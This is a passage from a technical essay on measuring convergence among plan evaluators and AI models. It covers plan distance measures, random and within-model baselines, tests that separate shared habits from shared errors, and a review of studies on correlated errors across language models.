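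| Mean distance | First panel | Second panel | Two random shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| States | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

The second panel's plans are closer to each other than random plans are, by both action and state distance. The first panel's plans are closer than random plans by action distance but farther apart by state distance. This last comparison is rough because P5 has six actions and is not one of the twenty.

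A mean distance below the baseline is not enough to show convergence, because small panels vary a lot. Three random evaluators all pick the same van a quarter of the time, and whenever they do, their mean action distance is 0.38 or less. They all pick the same road equally often, so a single problem with three evaluators can't establish convergence on a road. With ten problems that each offer two equally good roads, three random evaluators would be unanimous on two or three of them on average, and unanimity on nine would be hard to attribute to chance.

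Frank, Paredes and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Planning Algorithms*, give a formal version of this baseline. They define a planner's bias as the distance between two probability distributions. One gives the chance that the planner returns each solution, and the other makes every solution equally likely. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, the bias on a problem with n solutions is

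log n − H, where H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

Here p(s) is the chance that the planner returns solution s, and H is the entropy, which is largest when the planner returns every solution equally often. With logarithms to base 2, an evaluator that always returns P1 has a bias of log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, and one that chooses at random among the twenty plans has a bias of 0.

Any planner that always gives the same answer is biased by this definition if the problem has more than one solution. Frank and colleagues therefore suggest measuring bias in properties of plans that matter to the user. If the property is the road, an evaluator that always goes through N has a bias of 1 bit, and one that does so nine times in ten has a bias of 0.53 bits. They are right that bias shrinks under this measure when one moves from plans to properties, because merging solutions can never increase the divergence. However,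 they attribute this to shrinking entropy, and lower entropy on its own would suggest more bias.

*Goal Force* (2026), a study of AI models that generate video, gave a model the task of toppling the last of six dominoes, which it could do by pushing any of the first five. The study's score is 1 if the model pushes all five equally often and 0.39 if it always pushes the same one. Over 26 runs the model scored 0.66, so it varied its plans but still pushed some dominoes more often than others.

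Biased evaluators don't necessarily converge, because bias is a property of one evaluator and convergence is a relation between several. An evaluator that always goes through N and another that always goes through S are equally biased but never agree. Evaluators biased in the same direction will tend to agree even if nothing else connects them. If three evaluators each independently go through N nine times in ten, they will all choose the same road 73% of the time, compared with 25% for evaluators that choose at random. Frank and colleagues ask whether ten planners given one problem would return the same plans, and whether planners with shared components would do so more often, but leave both questions open.

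### Choosing a realistic baseline

The twenty-plan baseline assumes that an evaluator is as likely to send the invoice first as last. This is doubtful, since most people would bill the customer at the end. Three evaluators choosing at random among all twenty plans would be as close as the second panel, whose state distance is 0.07, less than 1% of the time. If everyone sends the invoice last, only four plans remain and the chance rises to 25%. In that case, the panel's similarity by states is mostly due to the convention of billing last.

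Allowing longer plans in the baseline can make evaluators appear to have converged when they have merely avoided waste. All 348 valid six-action plans contain one unnecessary action, and a baseline that weighted every plan of up to six actions equally would consist almost entirely of these padded plans. Limiting the baseline to plans of nearly the lowest cost is reasonable if the evaluators are competent, but the limit needs a justification that does not come from their own plans.

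If a problem exists only as a simulator and its plans can't all be listed, a researcher could take the baseline from a search. Benke and colleagues extract plans from a search tree in order of estimated quality. Such a sample reflects the biases of the search program, so it is a weaker baseline than a full list.

Plans from a diverse planner make a misleading baseline because the planner is designed to produce plans that differ. A set with one plan for each combination of van and road has a mean action distance of 0.78, so evaluators who chose at random and averaged 0.59 would appear to have converged. The planner's plans may also be much worse than anything an evaluator would propose. On three problems that Sohrabi and colleagues report, the average cost of plans from LPG-d was 2.3 to 11 times that of the plans they selected from groups of low-cost plans.

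The opposite error is to choose a baseline of such unrelated items that any related pair would seem similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models' answers to the same open-ended questions, and compared them with answers to unrelated questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that the typical similarity was about 0.11 for answers to unrelated questions, but 0.70 to 0.72 for answers to the same question that expressed different ideas. Much of the reported similarity therefore came from answering the same question. The original pairs still exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some excess remained. The equivalent mistake in planning would be to use the distance between delivery plans and satellite-pointing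 plans as the baseline. The two kinds of plan share no actions, so any two delivery plans would seem close by comparison.

Repeated runs of one model show how much an evaluator differs from itself, which provides a reference at the other end of the scale. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) compared sequences of tool calls from eight models to test whether models take the same steps when a task is in another language. A model often took different steps even when it received the same task twice in the same language, so they divided the similarity across languages by the similarity between repeated runs. With randomness in the models' word choice switched off, this ratio was 71% to 73% for four models.

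Even that figure depends on the baseline. Unrelated sequences agreed more than half the time by chance, partly because there were only five tools, and correcting for chance agreement cut the result to about a fifth. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that short sequences scored higher than long ones and that two empty sequences scored as identical. When they ranked the four models by the uncorrected gap between languages, the order nearly reversed between two randomness settings.

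Qiu and colleagues combine both references in one score:

(random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

The score is 1 if two models differ no more than repeated runs of one model do, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs. Suppose the action distance is 0.15 between repeated runs of an evaluator and 0.25 between different evaluators. With the random baseline of 0.59, the score is (0.59 − 0.25)/(0.59 − 0.15), or 0.77. Qiu and colleagues drew their random pairs from different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism suggests that this baseline is too easy to beat, so a planning study can instead use random valid plans for the same problem.

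### Why evaluators might agree

Agreement beyond the baseline can still have several causes, and a distance between finished plans cannot separate them. Changing the problem often can.

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Few good plans exist | Have a planner list the good plans |
| One plan is clearly cheapest | Make it more expensive and see whether the evaluators switch |
| Shared habit | Swap the names or the order of equivalent options |
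| Shared error | Check the plans, then vary the fact that the evaluators missed |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, tried to remove the first cause when comparing how 18 models used software tools to handle customer requests. To cancel a flight, for example, a model has to call the cancellation tool, so agreement on that call is no evidence of shared habits, whereas agreement on an optional step, such as looking up the booking first, is more informative. They counted a tool as mandatory for a task if every successful model used it, and compared models only on the other tools.

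This rule can classify an action as mandatory when the evaluators merely share a habit. In the first panel, all three evaluators load v1 and drive it through N, so the rule would treat these actions as mandatory and remove them from the comparison, leaving only v2's pointless drive. If the problem has a formal description, a planner can test whether an action is necessary. For example, it can forbid the drive from D to N and search again. If it finds another good plan, the drive was optional.

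Habit is easy to test for on the delivery problem because the two roads are interchangeable in the formal description. If evaluators choose N because it comes first in the text, they should switch to S when S comes first. If they choose it for its name, they should switch roads when the two names are swapped.

Plan distances measure only whether evaluators agree, not whether their plans work, so they can't reveal a shared error on their own. If the problem text now includes the sentence "The road through N is closed" and all three evaluators still return P1, all three distances are 0. They would also be 0 if all three evaluators had correctly returned P3.

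If a researcher also forgets to add the closure to the formal description, VAL will accept P1 and the shared error will look like a shared strategy. The omission also affects comparisons with an evaluator that noticed the closure and returned P3. The state-sequence distance between P1 and P3 is 0.10 when the description omits the closure. Adding the closure stops the simulation of P1 after the loading, which raises the distance to 0.80 under the full-difference rule.

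The closure also changes what agreement means. Only ten of the twenty shortest plans remain valid, and they all go through S. Three evaluators who choose S may simply have read the text, so their agreement isn't evidence of a common habit. Three who choose N have all made the same mistake, but they may have made it independently. If each evaluator misses the closure in 10% of runs and their errors are independent, all three should miss it together in 0.1% of runs. A joint rate of 5% would be fifty times that, which would suggest that the errors are not independent.

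A high joint error rate can arise because some texts are harder than others, even if the models share no weakness. Suppose half the texts state the closure plainly and no evaluator misses it, while the other half bury it in a long paragraph and each evaluator misses it 20% of the time. Each evaluator's average error rate is still 10%, but all three fail together in 0.4% of cases, four times the simple prediction of 0.1%, although their errors are independent on every text. The comparison should therefore use repeated runs on each text separately.

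To find out why the evaluators went through N, a researcher could close S instead. Evaluators who ignore closures and prefer N would still go through N, which would now be correct, while those who misread which road is closed would go through S. If N is closed and moving the sentence about the closure to the end of the text makes all the evaluators choose S, they had probably overlooked that sentence before.

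### What studies of several models have measured

No published study appears to have used the action, causal-link and state distances to compare several AI models' plans with one another. Armony and colleagues scored each model's plans against a reference plan from a conventional planner, and Porfirio and colleagues compared models' plans with people's. Distances from a shared reference plan can't establish that two models agree, because two plans can be equally far from it and still differ. For example, P2 and a plan that sends v2 through S are both 0.89 from P1 by action distance, but 0.57 from each other.

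Most of the evidence that models converge comes from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

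The random baseline in that study treats all wrong answers as equally likely to be chosen. But a well-designed wrong answer can attract models that have nothing else in common, just as a badly placed sentence can make every evaluator miss a closed road. This may also explain why, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The practical consequence is the same whatever the cause: a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

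*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that keeps each model's pattern of wrong answers but shuffles which question each answer belongs to. Its four models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, were all wrong on 6 of 46 difficult science questions. The excess of matching wrong answers was not statistically significant, but the test included only 12 such answers, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

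In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used the other models in their study to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They then tested whether a distance between two models' ordinary writing could predict how often the models failed together on ten separate tests. With 38 models, they compared an embedding distance with a version of the compression distance corrected for character frequency.

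The study's measure of shared failure was 0.14 both for the pairs closest by embeddings and for the pairs farthest apart. By corrected compression distance, it fell from 0.17 for the closest pairs to 0.09 for the farthest. Without the correction, pairs farther apart by compression distance had slightly more shared failure. The relationship with corrected distance is modest, and the study does not show that choosing models by this distance would make a panel more reliable. But this kind of test is useful, and researchers have not yet applied it to plan distances. They can check whether a distance meant to identify evaluators that will not fail together predicts joint failures on new problems.

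In the work closest to plan comparison, Yang and colleagues used records of what models did to measure how similar each model was to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its choice of optional tools, its habits between consecutive steps, and the way it reused earlier results. Averaged over the three measures, pairs of models from the same company scored 5.9 percentage points higher than pairs from different companies. Which model was most like Claude again depended on the measure. Among models from other companies, the thinking version of Kimi-K2 ranked first in tool choice and reuse of results, but sixth in habits between steps.

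Two of these measures are much coarser than the planning distances. The measure for reusing results compares overall rates, such as how often a model passes the output of one tool to another, so two models could score as similar even if they connect entirely different steps. The causal-link distance would count those connections as different.

*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) compared the action sequences of 100 models on household tasks, text games and other problems by whether they began with the same action and where they first diverged. The point of divergence is easy to interpret, since P1 and P3 separate at the second step, where their roads differ. But P1 and P4 separate at the first step only because of the invoice. The study used one run per model and task, so the differences between models include variation between runs of the same model.

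### Matching the distance to the claim

"The evaluators converged" is too vague to test. If the claim is that they used the same resources, it can be tested by applying the action-set formula to the vans alone. The second panel then has a distance of 0 and the first has 0.33, because P5 also moves v2, even though the first panel has the lower ordinary action distance. Claims about dependencies should be tested with the causal-link distance, and claims about the course of events with the state-sequence distance.

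Anyone making a claim about strategy needs to define the term before looking at the plans. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) gives an AI judge such a definition for solutions to mathematics problems. Two solutions should usually count as one approach if a single sentence explains why both work. For the delivery plans, the result depends on how detailed the sentence is. "A van takes the parcel to the customer" covers all five plans, while "a van takes the parcel through N" excludes P3.

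*Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues, 2025) uses logic to define the features in behaviour planning exactly, as statements about the course of a plan, such as "the invoice is not sent until the parcel is at C". That statement separates P4 from the other four plans, and "the parcel is at N at some point" would separate P3 if the description recorded where the parcel is while it is in a van.

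A list of strategies can also replace the list of plans as a baseline. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compiled the known valid strategies for each of 80 mathematics problems and added new ones that models found. If every evaluator uses the same strategy, their agreement is more informative on a problem with six known strategies than on a problem with one. Some strategies are much easier to find than others, so treating them as equally likely is still only a starting point.

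| Claim about the evaluators | Suitable distance | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| They used the same resources | Action-set formula, applied only to the vans or other resources | Treats identical vans as different and counts a van that makes only a pointless trip |
| Their plans had the same dependencies | Causal-link distance, with every possible supplier of a fact recorded | Misses any dependency that the problem description leaves out |
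| Their plans followed the same course of events | State-sequence distance, without facts that never change, and with time warping if delays don't matter | Can make a brief but important difference, such as the road, look negligible |
| They had the same strategy | Share of differing features, from a list that someone with a stated purpose chose in advance | Depends on who chose the features and why |
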